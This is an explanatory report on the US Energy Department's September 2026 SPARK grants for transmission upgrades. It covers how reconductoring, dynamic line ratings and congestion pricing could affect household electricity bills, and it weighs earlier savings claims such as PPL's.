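# How the US Energy Department's September 2026 grid upgrade funding may affect household electricity bills

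## What did the Energy Department announce, and what does an electricity bill pay for?

On 24 September 2026, the US Department of Energy (DOE) announced that it intended to help pay for 31 projects on the country's power grid. Most of the work concerns transmission, the high-voltage lines that carry electricity over long distances. DOE's press release, *Energy Department Announces Speed to Power Investments Across 26 States* (2026), says the projects will lower electricity costs for approximately 100 million Americans. Six days later, in TechRadar's *US government reveals $5.25 billion spending on boosting national grid*, Amir (2026) asked how the spending would affect energy bills. Answering that question starts with what DOE has committed to and what an electricity bill pays for.

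### The September announcement

The 31 projects are in 26 states. The Department of Energy (DOE) plans to contribute $1.9 billion, and grant recipients are to add $3.35 billion, for a total of $5.25 billion. According to DOE, recipients will reconductor or rebuild more than 1,500 miles of line. Reconductoring means replacing an existing line's wires with ones that carry more power, usually on the same route. Recipients will also install grid-enhancing technologies on nearly 21,000 more miles of line. These technologies are sensors, controls and software that allow existing lines to safely carry more power or that steer power away from full lines. DOE expects the program to make over 23 gigawatts of additional capacity available.

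In *Energy Department will spend $2 billion to squeeze more electricity*, the Associated Press report on the announcement, Levy and Daly (2026) compared that last figure to the needs of 16 million homes. But the program mainly adds transfer capacity, the amount of power that lines can carry between places, and power plants still have to produce the electricity.

Some headlines also overstated the government's share. Amir's described the $5.25 billion as US government spending, although the summary beneath it mentioned nearly $2 billion of federal money. Mishra (2026), in *US DoE plans to invest $5.25bn in 31 electricity grid upgrades*, likewise attributed the full sum to DOE. Daly (2026), in *The Energy Department to spend nearly $2 billion to squeeze more power*, gave only the federal amount. The difference matters for bills because federal taxpayers cover only about 36 cents of each dollar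 in the program. The rest comes from the recipients, many of which are utilities that can seek to recover the money from their customers.

The claim about consumers also varies in strength. According to DOE's release, the projects are "to" lower costs for about 100 million people, while Levy and Daly report that officials said the upgrades "could" do so. Neither account includes an amount per household or a date. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told reporters that work should begin right away and that he hoped for some gains before the winter, when extreme weather can raise prices. He said he did not know whether the projects would have gone ahead without federal money. Many had already been under consideration, but the recipients had not "quite pulled the trigger".

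### Where the money comes from

The grant program is called SPARK, short for Speed to Power through Accelerated Reconductoring and other Key Advanced Transmission Technology Upgrades. The name is new, but Congress provided the money in the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021, which President Biden signed. That law authorized up to $10.5 billion over five years for the Grid Resilience and Innovation Partnerships, or GRIP, a set of competitive grants to states, tribes, utilities and others.

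DOE ran two rounds of GRIP under Biden. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported then that the program had committed $7.6 billion and drawn applications for projects totaling about $50 billion. It also reported that DOE planned a third round for the following year. SPARK is that third round, with a narrower purpose. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $1.9B Investment in Critical Grid Infrastructure* (2026) said on 12 March 2026 that the Trump administration wanted fast upgrades that use existing rights of way, the strips of land that lines already occupy.

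The new emphasis has much to do with data centers. SPARK is part of Speed to Power, a wider initiative that DOE launched in September 2025. The Department of Energy's *Speed to Power* page presents the initiative as a way to "win the AI race" while meeting rising demand for affordable power. The initiative therefore has several aims, including lowering bills and serving large new customers.

The Department of Energy set out the rules in its formal call for projects, *Speed to Power through Accelerated Reconductoring* (2026). It divided the money into three funding areas, each based on a different section of the 2021 law.

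| Funding area | Main applicants | Approximate federal money | Expected size of each grant | Expected number of grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid Resilience | Grid operators, line owners, power producers, local distributors | $427 million | $10–100 million | 5–10 |
| Smart Grid | Companies, nonprofits, universities, tribes, state and local governments | $614 million | $10–50 million | 25–40 |
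| Grid Innovation | States, tribes, local governments, utility commissions | $862 million | $100–250 million | 3–8 |

In all three areas, recipients must normally supply at least half of a project's total cost, a contribution DOE calls the cost share. Small utilities applying under Grid Resilience need to supply only a quarter, and the law reserves 30 percent of that area's money for them. For the selected projects, recipients are contributing an average of about $1.76 for every federal dollar, well above the minimum. This lets the federal money support more work, but it also leaves recipients with more to recover from other sources.

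The Department of Energy (DOE) also set targets in its slides for applicants, *Speed to Power through Accelerated Reconductoring*. Physical upgrades should increase the power a line or route can carry by at least 50 percent, and operational or digital upgrades by at least 25 percent. For affordability, DOE listed verified savings in production or capital costs and a payback period of ten years or less. These criteria describe savings to the power system, so a project can meet them without any particular household paying less.

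In the call, the Department of Energy ruled out projects that include wind or solar generation because it wanted to add "dispatchable" capacity soon, meaning plants that operators can turn up or down on demand. This affects where the savings might come from, though an improved line may still carry power from existing wind and solar plants.

### Selected, but not yet funded

In September DOE chose which applicants it would negotiate with over $1.9 billion in funding, but it did not pay out the money. Each applicant must still agree on terms with the department, and those seeking Smart Grid or Grid Innovation funding must also submit a cybersecurity plan before receiving any money. Environmental reviews and permits may follow.

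As of early December 2026, the Department of Energy (DOE) had reported no signed SPARK awards. On its program page, DOE still stated an "intention to help fund" the 31 projects, and it expected to make the awards between October 2026 and January 2027. DOE may have signed some agreements without announcing them, but no public information confirms that any of the 31 grants is final.

Even after signing an award, the Department of Energy will review each project at set points, when it can continue the funding, redirect the work, hold money back or stop paying. The permitted reasons for stopping include poor progress, a lack of funds and a "change in strategic direction". Projects have up to 48 months, so the last could run until late 2030 or January 2031. Recipients pay their own share gradually over the same period.

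### Who is to receive the grants

The recipients include utilities, customer-owned electric cooperatives and state agencies in Colorado, Indiana, Ohio and Oklahoma. The four agencies are the largest recipients. Levy and Daly put the agencies' combined grants at $810 million, or roughly 43 percent of the federal money. That is close to the $862 million set aside for Grid Innovation, the funding area open only to public bodies, so these four grants probably account for most of it.

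Two other recipients give an idea of what the money buys:

- PPL, a utility in eastern Pennsylvania, said that it would receive $71.5 million to modernize about 30 miles of an existing high-voltage line. Two data centers opened in its territory in 2026 and six more are under construction. PPL says that its peak demand could grow fivefold by 2032.
- The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, plans to upgrade about 125 miles of line in Tennessee, Alabama and North Carolina. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Backs Major Grid Expansion Across Eight States to Strengthen Reliability* (2026) gives the project's cost as $159.7 million and the expected gain as about 1,900 megawatts of transmission capacity. DOE's totals for TVA imply a federal share of about $80 million, or half.

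### Other grid announcements that autumn

DOE made several more transmission announcements in October and November, and it would be a mistake to add them all to SPARK.

The SPARK selections include the Three Corners Connector, a planned direct-current line between Colorado and the Oklahoma Panhandle. Pattanaik (2026), in *US DoE selects Three Corners Connector for SPARK programme*, reported on 8 October that DOE had chosen the project to enter negotiations for potential funding. Enerdata's *Three Corners Connector (US) secures potential federal support* (2026), which draws on the developer's own press release, gives the same account. Since Colorado and Oklahoma agencies are among the September recipients, the line's grant is most likely part of the $1.9 billion rather than additional to it. The selection also shows that SPARK goes somewhat beyond upgrading existing lines, as its call for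 projects allowed for large links between regions.

On 13 October, the Department of Energy announced a second TVA grant of $250 million for 84 TVA transmission and distribution projects in eight states, with the applicants contributing about $331 million more. The grant comes under GRIP, and DOE described it as separate from TVA's SPARK project. This grant, too, still depends on a signed agreement.

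Two further announcements also look separate from SPARK. *US Department of Energy allocates $967m to modernise power grid* (Pattanaik, 2026) described nearly $967 million as an additional allocation on 21 October. In November, *DOE-funded transmission projects could boost East-West transfer capacity 440%* (Howland, 2026) reported funding for a 1.8-gigawatt direct-current line in Wyoming. DOE had already assigned all of SPARK's $1.9 billion in September, so neither sum should be added to the SPARK total. For the Wyoming line, this is an inference from the budget, which DOE's final list of awards may correct.

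### The parts of a household bill

To see where any of this could show up for a household, it helps to take a bill apart. In its simplest form:

monthly bill = fixed charges + (price per kilowatt-hour × kilowatt-hours used)

The retail rate consists of the price per kilowatt-hour and any fixed charges. Bills and rates don't always change together. For example, a household that runs its air conditioning through a hot July gets a larger bill even if the rate stays the same.

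The retail rate combines several costs. Utilities label them differently, and many bills show only two lines, supply and delivery, but the underlying costs are much the same everywhere.

| Part | What it pays for | Who sets the price |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Fuel and other costs of producing the electricity | Wholesale markets, or state regulators where the utility owns its plants |
| Capacity | Keeping enough power plants available for the hours of highest demand | Auctions in some regions; elsewhere utilities recover the cost of plants through regulated rates |
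| Transmission | High-voltage lines and their substations | Mostly the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission |
| Distribution | Local poles, wires, transformers and meters | State regulators, city governments or cooperative boards |
| Taxes and other charges | State and local taxes, aid for low-income customers, efficiency programs, storm repairs | Legislatures and regulators |

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), DOE's statistical agency, put the national average residential price for 2024 at about 16.5 cents per kilowatt-hour and the average monthly bill at a little over $140, which corresponds to roughly 860 kilowatt-hours of use. Prices varied widely by state. Households in the cheapest states paid around 11 or 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, and those in Hawaii paid more than 40. Bills have gone up since, and Levy and Daly noted in September 2026 that they were rising faster than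 inflation in many parts of the country.

The EIA also divides the average price of electricity into generation, transmission and distribution. In its estimates from the early 2020s, generation made up somewhat more than half, distribution a little under a third, and transmission about an eighth. On a $140 bill, that would be around $80 for generation, just over $40 for distribution and less than $20 for transmission. These shares are only a rough guide for households because they cover all customers, including factories, which take power at higher voltages and so use less of the local network. The EIA also doesn't show taxes separately, and it includes capacity in generation.

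SPARK pays for work on transmission, the smallest of the three parts of a bill, but most of the hoped-for savings would come from generation, the largest. Better lines can relieve congestion, which occurs when a full line keeps cheaper power from reaching customers and more expensive local plants must run instead. A project can therefore lower the generation part of a bill while its cost raises the transmission part. Neither effect changes the distribution part, so a household could benefit from a SPARK project and still see its total bill rise because its utility is replacing old poles.

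### From wholesale prices to retail rates

Most households never pay the wholesale price, which is what utilities and other suppliers pay generators for power. In organized markets, that price varies by location and changes hourly or even every few minutes. Household rates change far less often because a utility or retail company buys power on households' behalf, on other terms. How long a fall in wholesale prices takes to reach household bills depends largely on the state.

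In much of the Southeast and the West, a single utility owns both the power plants and the wires, and the state commission sets its rates. The commission sets the main part of the rate in a formal proceeding called a rate case, which often takes most of a year, and utilities may go several years between cases. Utilities usually recover the cost of fuel and purchased power faster, through a separate charge that they can adjust monthly in some states and yearly in others, so that customers pay roughly what the utility paid. If a better line let the utility spend less on gas or buy cheaper power from a neighbor, it would normally pass on the saving through this charge. Savings from no longer needing to build a plant would take much longer to reach customers, because they come from avoiding future rate increases.

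In other states, including Pennsylvania, Ohio, New Jersey and Texas, the local utility delivers the power, but households can choose which company supplies it. A household on a one-year fixed-price plan pays the same supply price until the plan ends. In most of these states, households that don't choose a supplier get a default service from the utility, which buys the power in advance, typically through auctions. PPL, a Pennsylvania utility, changes its default price every June and December.

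In New Jersey, changes in supply prices reach household bills slowly by design. To shield customers from sudden jumps, utilities buy about a third of their default household supply at auction each year, on three-year contracts. Suppose that supply accounts for $80 of a $140 monthly bill, and that contract prices drop by 10 percent and stay there. The household saves about $2.70 a month after the first auction, when only a third of the supply is cheaper. The saving reaches about $5.30 after the second auction and the full $8 after the third, which is less than 6 percent of the whole bill. The same arrangement delays increases, so a household may still be paying for an earlier price spike while wholesale prices are falling.

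PJM, which runs the grid and wholesale markets in all or part of 13 mid-Atlantic and midwestern states and Washington, DC, also runs a capacity market, holding auctions that pay power plants to be available in a future year. A new line that eases a local shortage can affect the capacity price only in auctions that account for the line, and customers start paying the new price when the year the auction covers begins. Texas has no capacity market, so a new line there cannot affect bills in this way.

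Cooperatives and public power systems have no shareholders to pay, and their boards or city councils set the rates. TVA, for instance, sells most of its power to local utilities, which resell it to households. It adjusts its fuel charge every month, so a saving from one of its SPARK lines could in principle appear on bills fairly soon after the line enters service, though it would be spread over millions of customers.

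## How can upgrades to existing power lines lower prices?

An upgraded line can lower prices if it brings customers cheaper power that the old line could not carry. How much power a line can carry depends mainly on how hot its wires get.

### What limits a line

When current flows through a wire, resistance heats it, so the metal expands and the wire sags between its towers. If it sags too far, it can come dangerously close to trees, roads or buildings. Too much heat also damages the wire and its fittings. Engineers therefore set a maximum temperature for each line, and the line's rating is the most current it can carry without exceeding that temperature. Older lines typically have aluminum strands around a steel core and a maximum temperature of roughly 100°C. Because a line's voltage stays nearly constant, 10 percent more current means about 10 percent more power.

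To calculate a rating, engineers use a heat balance. A wire's temperature holds steady when the heat it gains from the current and the sun equals the heat it loses to the air and by radiation:

I²R + heat from the sun = heat lost to the air + heat radiated

Here I is the current and R is the wire's resistance. Abboud, Gentle and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity Effects of High Temperature Overhead Conductors to Line Rating Variables*, solve the equation for the highest safe current:

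highest current = √[(heat lost to the air + heat radiated − heat from the sun) ÷ R]

A power line can carry more current in cold weather because a hot wire loses heat faster to cold air. Kluge (2017), in *IEEE 738 Temperature Ratings*, gives an example of a wire with a maximum temperature of 93°C, in air at 32°C in summer and 0°C in winter. The wire can be 61 degrees hotter than the air in summer and 93 degrees hotter in winter. If heat loss is proportional to that difference, the wire can lose about 50 percent more heat in winter. Because heating depends on the square of the current, the wire can carry about 24 percent more current, ignoring heat from the sun.

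Wind matters even more. In the formula that Abboud and colleagues use for light winds, heat loss to the air increases with wind speed to the power of 0.6. Doubling a light breeze therefore increases this cooling by about 52 percent and the safe current by roughly 23 percent, again ignoring the sun and radiation. Going from a hot day to a freezing one raises the safe current by about as much. Wind blowing along a line cools it only about a third as much as wind blowing across it.

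Utilities have traditionally given each line a fixed rating that assumes hot, sunny weather with little wind. They calculate it using a standard from IEEE, an engineering association, but the standard does not recommend particular weather conditions, so their assumptions vary. Abboud and colleagues compared the assumptions of ten grid operators and utilities. One set of PJM guidelines assumed no wind, while two utilities in the central US assumed about 4 miles per hour. Because of these and other differences, including in the maximum temperature, the rating of the same medium-sized wire ranged from 756 to 1,246 amps.

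Factors other than heat can also limit how much power a line carries. On a long line, the voltage may drop too far or the system may become unstable before the wires get too hot. Operators must also leave enough spare capacity on the network for the remaining lines to carry the power if one fails. An upgrade that deals only with heat won't help much where one of these other limits applies.

### Carrying more power on the same route

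Reconductoring raises the temperature at which a line can safely run and often lowers its resistance. Some newer wires use softened aluminum around a strong steel core that carries the weight. Others have a carbon-fiber composite core, which expands very little when hot. According to *Utility Perspectives on Making Grid-Enhancing Technologies Work* (Okullo, Caspary and colleagues, 2025), most of these wires can run continuously at 150 to 200°C, and crews can usually hang them on the existing towers.

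Okullo and colleagues put the typical gain in capacity at 25 to 100 percent. The upper end is consistent with calculations by Abboud and colleagues, in which wires rated for 250°C could carry 85 to 103 percent more current than conventional wires of the same size. For one 240-mile project in Texas, Okullo and colleagues give a gain of 40 percent, but two industry groups, the AMP and WATT Coalitions, say in their presentation *Advanced Transmission Technologies* that capacity doubled.

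Estimates of how long the work takes also differ. *Unlocking Transmission Efficiency through Grid Enhancement Solutions* (Arent, Heath and Kaufman, 2026) cites pilot projects that took from several months to a year. A DOE chart that Okullo and colleagues reproduce shows 18 to 36 months. Either way, a utility that starts replacing wires in late 2026 is unlikely to finish before winter ends.

Dynamic line rating is quicker because the wires stay in place. Sensors on or near the line measure the weather or the state of the wire, and software recalculates the safe limit every few minutes. With forecasts, operators can also use the method to plan the next day's supply. Levy and Daly reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright described a version that uses optical fibers already in the lines to track temperature and wind.

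Dynamic rating can raise a line's limit by 10 to 40 percent in favorable weather, according to Okullo and colleagues. DOE's SPARK target for digital upgrades is at least 25 percent, so some installations would not meet it on their own. The gain over current practice may also be smaller, because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered transmission providers in 2021 to start adjusting their short-term ratings for air temperature, which typically adds 5 to 10 percent. Some of the benefit of cold weather should therefore come even without SPARK.

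The main weakness of dynamic rating is that its benefit depends on the weather. On a hot, still afternoon, when air conditioners are pushing up demand, a line may have little or no capacity beyond its fixed rating, and its true limit may even be lower. FERC left dynamic rating off the list of technologies that utilities must consider when they study new power plant connections, because it might not guarantee reliable service in all hours.

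Power flow control addresses a different problem. Power divides among all available paths according to their electrical properties, regardless of how much spare capacity each has. Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 500 MW, but 60 percent of the power flows over one of them. That line is full when the total reaches about 833 MW, even though the other is carrying only 333 MW. A device that evens out the split raises the total to 1,000 MW, a 20 percent gain, without changing either line's rating.

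Older devices of this kind have been in use for decades, and newer ones are modular and quick to install. In a 2016 pilot in Ireland, crews installed one and switched it on in five hours. The capacity gained depends on the surrounding network, so there is no typical percentage. In Britain, National Grid's devices freed up 1.5 GW according to Okullo and colleagues, and 2 GW according to Arent and colleagues. The method can't help if the parallel lines are full too.

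Switching software, which engineers call topology optimization, looks for circuit breakers that operators could open or close to steer power away from a full line. Disconnecting a line can increase the total power that gets through, because it moves power off the path that fills up first. Grid operators in the Midwest and Texas already use the method. The gain varies, as it does with power flow control, and operators have to check that the rearranged network could still withstand the loss of another line.

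These methods can work together, but their gains don't simply add up. Abboud and colleagues found that changing the air temperature across their test range moved the current limit of a medium-sized wire by 319 amps for the conventional version, but by only 128 amps for the high-temperature version. A utility that has already switched to high-temperature wires therefore gains less from adjusting the limit for cold air.

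One SPARK project combines new wires with dynamic ratings. Pitch Aeronautics plans to put sensors on lines owned by Ameren, a utility in Missouri and Illinois, and Ameren will replace the wires on two stretches of high-voltage line. The project would cost about $75.6 million, including $37 million in federal money, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Department of Energy Selects Pitch Aeronautics for Grid Upgrade Plan* (2026). Ameren expects the two stretches to carry more than twice as much power as they do now, in any weather. It has not estimated how much its customers might save.

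Arent and colleagues caution that few independent evaluations of these technologies exist. The figures above for typical gains come largely from utilities, manufacturers and government laboratories, and they are for lines where the technology suited the problem.

### Congestion and location-based prices

Extra capacity on a power line saves money only when the line is full and cheaper power is available at the other end. PJM, the mid-Atlantic and midwestern grid operator, faced this situation during two hot spells around September 2026. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Reviews September Hot Weather Operations* (2026) reports that in the hours after sunset, line limits "bottled" some power plants' output while parts of Washington, DC, Maryland and Virginia were congested.

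In PJM and other organized markets, congestion affects the wholesale price. The operator calculates a price for each location, based on the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour (MWh) there. If no line is full, prices are nearly the same everywhere. When a line fills up, the next megawatt-hour for the area it supplies must come from a more expensive local plant, and the price there goes up. *Constraint Based Congestion Calculations* (2020), a paper by PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, explains that customers in that area then pay the higher price for all their energy, including the part that comes from cheap plants. Each plant receives only the price at its own location.

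Suppose a city needs 1,000 MW. Distant plants charge $30 per MWh, or 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, and can supply as much as the line will carry. Plants in the city charge $60 per MWh. The table shows one hour under four conditions.

| Condition | Distant supply | Local supply | Cost of supply | City's wholesale price | Congestion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line carries 600 MW | 600 MW | 400 MW | $42,000 | $60 | $18,000 |
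| Line carries 720 MW | 720 MW | 280 MW | $38,400 | $60 | $21,600 |
| Line has room for all the city needs | 1,000 MW | 0 MW | $30,000 | $30 | $0 |
| Line carries 720 MW, and a 120 MW data center opens in the city | 720 MW | 400 MW | $45,600 | $60 | $21,600 |

Raising the limit from 600 to 720 MW replaces 120 MW of local power with power that costs $30 less per MWh, which cuts generating costs by $3,600 an hour. But the city still needs local plants for its last 280 MW, so the wholesale price stays at $60 and customers still pay $60,000 an hour.

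The saving goes into congestion revenue, the difference between what customers pay and what the plants receive. After the upgrade, customers pay $60,000 and the plants receive $38,400, leaving the market operator with $21,600. If the operator returns all congestion revenue to customers, the upgrade lowers their net cost from $42,000 to $38,400. If it returns none, they pay $60,000 with or without the upgrade.

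The wholesale price falls only when the line can carry all the power the city needs. With 990 MW of capacity, the price is still $60, and just past 1,000 MW it drops to $30. In real markets, the price changes less abruptly because local plants have different costs. A smaller upgrade may displace the most expensive plant and leave a somewhat cheaper one to set the price.

If one utility owns both the plants and the lines, the $3,600 would reach customers through the utility's fuel charge, and there would be no congestion revenue to return.

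The example also shows why congestion revenue is a poor measure of what an upgrade could save. Congestion revenue rose by $3,600 even though the cost of supply fell by the same amount. In the original case, the city's congestion revenue is $18,000 an hour, but a line of unlimited size would cut the cost of supply by only $12,000. For the same reason, although Arent and colleagues put congestion costs at $5 billion to $20 billion a year nationwide, removing every bottleneck would not save that whole sum.

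### How much congestion revenue customers get back

Customers in organized markets get back some of the congestion revenue, but not necessarily all of it. PJM returns it indirectly, through financial rights to the revenue from particular paths. It allocates claims on these rights to the utilities and other suppliers that serve customers, which can use the rights or take a share of the proceeds when PJM auctions them. If the allocation doesn't match how power flows, or the rights sell for less than they turn out to be worth, some of the money goes to other holders of the rights, such as trading firms.

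The share that customers get back was 83.1 percent from June 2023 to May 2024, according to Monitoring Analytics' 2024 press release *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive*. It fell to 55.3 percent in the first ten months of the 2025–26 year, according to a later release with the same title. Monitoring Analytics blames the shortfall on the design of the market for these rights, and calculates that customers have missed out on $6.8 billion since 2011.

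At a return rate of 55.3 percent, customers in the example would save about $2,000 an hour from the upgrade instead of $3,600. The rest would go to other holders of the rights.

MyChesCo's *PJM Market Report Finds Energy Markets Competitive, Capacity Markets Not* reports that PJM's congestion costs rose 80.9 percent in 2025 to $3.17 billion. In the first quarter of 2026, they were about $2 billion, four times as much as a year earlier.

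According to Monitoring Analytics (2026), two kinds of credit from these rights together returned about $6 per MWh in the first half of 2026. Energy cost PJM's customers $72.68 per MWh after the credits, so it would have cost nearly $79 without them. Over the whole of 2025, the same credits were worth $2.90 per MWh, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 annual state of the market report for PJM* (2026). The credits go to the companies that supply households, not to the households.

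### When demand grows too

Suppose a 120 MW data center opens in the city after the upgrade. The city now needs 1,120 MW and the line still brings in 720 MW, so local plants supply 400 MW and the wholesale price is $60, both the same as before the upgrade. A household comparing its bills from before the upgrade and after the data center opened might see no sign that the upgrade had helped.

It is fairer to compare this cost with what the city would have paid if the data center had opened without the upgrade. Local plants would have had to supply 520 MW, and the total cost would have been $49,200 an hour rather than $45,600, so the upgrade still saves $3,600 an hour. It could also prevent a jump in the price. If the city had only 400 MW of local plants at $60 and the next ones cost $90, the data center would have raised the price to $90 for everyone without the upgrade.

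How much of the saving the original customers keep depends on who gets the congestion revenue. If the operator returns all of it evenly across all demand, including the data center's, the average net cost is about $40.70 per MWh. That is less than the $42 customers paid before the upgrade but more than the $38.40 they would have paid without the data center, so the original customers keep about $1,300 of the $3,600 saving. If they receive all the congestion revenue instead, their net cost stays at $38.40 and the data center pays the full $60. In practice, the outcome will depend on the rules for connecting and charging large customers.

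### Other ways an upgrade can save money

A better line can reduce how much capacity an area has to buy locally. Suppose the city needs access to 1,200 MW to safely meet demand in its peak hour. If an upgrade raises the amount it can import from 600 MW to 720 MW, the capacity it needs from nearby plants falls from 600 MW to 480 MW. This saves money when local plants charge more for being available than distant ones do, and it may make it harder for the few local owners to hold out for a high price. But planners have to be confident that the extra import capacity will be available in that hour, and dynamic ratings, unlike new wires, may not provide it in all weather.

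Upgrades can also postpone new lines. The Department of Energy's *SPARK Informational Webinar* lists this among the expected benefits of both reconductoring and grid-enhancing technologies. At an interest rate of 7 percent, putting off a $100 million line for five years is worth about $29 million today. Customers benefit only if the utility actually postpones the line and doesn't just spend the money on something else. Shawn Schukar, who heads Ameren's transmission business, said the technology in its SPARK project doesn't remove the need for new lines.

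*Unlocking Power* (2024), a guide from the renewable energy group ACORE, notes that grid-enhancing technologies can also add capacity while a line is out of service or a new one is under construction. Such outages can cause congestion on a network that normally has little.

New wires may also waste less electricity. The AMP and WATT Coalitions cite a 30 percent reduction in losses on the Texas project and a 20 percent reduction on a Montana-Dakota Utilities line. The saving is largest if the line keeps carrying the same amount of power. Losses rise with the square of the current, so doubling the current makes them 2.8 times as large as before, even if the new wire has 30 percent less resistance. A utility therefore can't get the full reduction in losses while also using the new wire to carry much more power.

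Finally, upgrades could soften price spikes in extreme weather, as Wright hopes they will this winter. Energy in PJM cost $156.87 per MWh in January 2026, up from $71.90 a year earlier (Monitoring Analytics, 2026). Dynamic ratings suit this problem well because they add the most capacity in cold, windy weather. But if the cold has raised gas prices across the whole region, the plants at both ends of a line are expensive to run, and moving more power between them saves little.

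### What can reduce the savings

Upgrading a line may just move the bottleneck to other equipment. Suppose Ameren-style new wires double the limit of the city's line from 600 to 1,200 MW, but a transformer at the city's end can handle only 750 MW. The usable gain is then 25 percent instead of 100 percent. The same thing happens if the next line along the route fills up. Adding up the gains on individual lines therefore doesn't give the total increase in power a region can import.

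An upgrade can also raise prices near the plants that produce cheap power. When a line is full, those plants have few buyers outside the area, which keeps local prices low. Added capacity lets more outside buyers compete for that power.

For example, suppose the area around the distant plants uses 500 MW, and only 1,150 MW of its plants can produce power for $30. The next ones cost $35. Before the upgrade, the area and the city together take 1,100 MW from these plants, so the distant price is $30. After the upgrade, they take 1,220 MW, and the distant price rises to $35. Customers in the distant area now pay $2,500 more an hour. The city's customers gain nothing, even if they get all the congestion revenue back. That revenue is still $18,000 an hour, because the line carries more power but the price difference between its two ends is smaller. The total cost of supply falls by $3,250 an hour,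 but the owners of the distant plants gain $5,750, which is the entire saving plus the extra $2,500 paid by customers in their area.

This example is an unfavorable case, and the city would be better off with a slightly different mix of plants. If a regulated utility owns the distant plants, its customers may receive part of the profit from the extra sales. Still, an upgrade can reduce the cost of running the power system without lowering the price households pay for power.

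Finally, an upgrade doesn't generate any power, so it helps only if there is spare power to carry. If the distant plants in the example could produce only 600 MW for the city, raising the line's limit to 720 MW would save nothing.

This matters especially in PJM, where power plants are scarce across the region. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* that capacity prices there reached the maximum the rules allow and the reserve shortfall grew. Better lines can help PJM use its existing plants more fully and import spare power from neighboring regions, but they can't make up for a shortage that affects the areas at both ends of a line.

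## What have earlier upgrades of this kind saved?

The most widely quoted saving comes from PPL, a Pennsylvania utility that DOE has also selected for a SPARK grant. Okullo and colleagues, writing for the Energy Systems Integration Group, a nonprofit association of power-system engineers, credit PPL's dynamic line ratings with raising line ratings by 15 percent. They also report $64 million in congestion savings "in one year" on an investment of less than $1 million. Jaffe (2026) repeated both results in an article about SPARK, *U.S. DOE launches $1.9 billion program to add advanced technologies*. But PPL's own data show that the $64 million is the difference between two winters on a single line.

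### PPL's $64 million

PPL spent about $1 million to put 18 sensors on more than 31 miles of high-voltage line, according to FERC's *Implementation of Dynamic Line Ratings* (2024). In 2022 data, the sensor-based limits on how much power the line could carry in normal operation were about 17 percent higher than limits already adjusted for air temperature. The 15 percent figure is therefore credible, and it is a gain over a fairly modern baseline.

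The savings are harder to determine. PPL told FERC that congestion on its line between Juniata and Cumberland cost about $66 million in the winter of 2021–22. The next winter, the first with dynamic ratings, it cost about $1.6 million. The $64.4 million difference matches the published figure.

Other estimates suggest that the first of those winters was unusually bad. PPL engineers Lehmann, Rosenberger and Elko (2022), in *Dynamic Line Ratings Operations Integration*, gave a projection of $23.5 million in congestion costs for 2025 on this line and two others between Susquehanna and Harwood. PPL vice president Quier (2023), in *DLR From the Utility Perspective*, listed $23 million a year as congestion that the technology had "eliminated", but that figure closely matches the earlier projection for 2025, which was still two years away.

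PPL had also agreed to replace the wires on the Juniata–Cumberland line, at a cost of about $9 million. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *Letter of Notification of PPL Electric Utilities Corporation for Approval to Reconductor* (2023) puts the expected benefit to customers at $107 million in present value over 15 years. At a discount rate of 7 percent, that is about $12 million a year, far less than $64 million.

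A comparison of two winters also can't separate the effect of the sensors from the effects of other changes. PJM (2024) cautioned that the figures did not account for congestion pushed to other areas or for other upgrades that affected congestion. The Juniata–Cumberland system ran for little more than a year before going out of service in December 2023, the same month as PPL's deadline for finishing the new wires.

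Accounts differ on how much dynamic ratings saved on the Susquehanna–Harwood lines. FERC reports that they eliminated congestion of $12 million a year, and adds this to the Juniata–Cumberland figure to get a reduction of about $77 million "annually". Tsuchida (2026), in *Ambient-Adjusted Ratings and Dynamic Line Ratings*, a paper for the renewable energy group ACORE, gives a winter saving of only $2 million. Even that would be more than the sensors cost, so PPL's project looks like a very good investment under any of these estimates, but it doesn't show that similar projects will save $64 million every year.

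The savings also went well beyond PPL's customers. PPL calculated that its customers would receive only 16 percent of the benefit from new wires on the Juniata–Cumberland line. Customers of Metropolitan Edison, another Pennsylvania utility, would receive 27 percent, and much of the rest would go to other utilities in Pennsylvania, Maryland and neighboring states. If the $64 million was spread the same way, PPL's customers gained about $10 million. PPL has about 1.4 million customers, according to InkFreeNews' *Federal, State Regulators Prod Utilities To Consider Technology For Grid Upgrade* (2023), so the average gain would have been a little over $7 for the winter.

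These sums don't include a benefit from Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, when PJM found that the dynamic limits on PPL's lines were higher than the temperature-adjusted ones. Without the higher limits, PJM would have had to change which power plants were running at a time when that would have been very difficult.

### Savings from other completed projects

Several other utilities and grid operators have reported savings from upgrades already in service. The table below includes MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest and part of the South.

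| Where | Period | Upgrade | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Electric Power, southern Texas | Yearly, since the 2010s | New wires on 240 miles of line | About $15 million a year |
| Evergy, Kansas and Missouri | First 14 months | New wires on 32 miles of line | Equal to the project's cost |
| MISO | 2024 | Switching to steer power off full lines | At least $24 million |
| Alliant Energy, Iowa and Wisconsin | Since 2021 | Switching | More than $30 million |
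| Austria | 2016 | Dynamic ratings on 15 percent of the transmission system | Almost $17 million |
| Italy | Yearly | Dynamic ratings, using 90 monitors | About $1.25 million per line |

The Texas figure comes from the AMP and WATT Coalitions, which represent makers of these technologies. The other US figures come from Okullo and colleagues. FERC collected the two European results and adds that the Italian project paid for itself within two years. Only the Texas and Alliant figures are described as savings to customers. The others measure congestion costs across the power system and don't show who gained. Alliant operates within MISO's region, so its savings may overlap with MISO's.

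Estimates for MISO also vary by source. In comments to Indiana's utility regulator, the WATT Coalition and AMP Coalition (2026) say switching saved over $100 million in 2024, including $57 million from a single change to the network. They cite NewGrid, a company that sells switching software. The lower figure, which Okullo and colleagues attribute to MISO itself, is safer to use.

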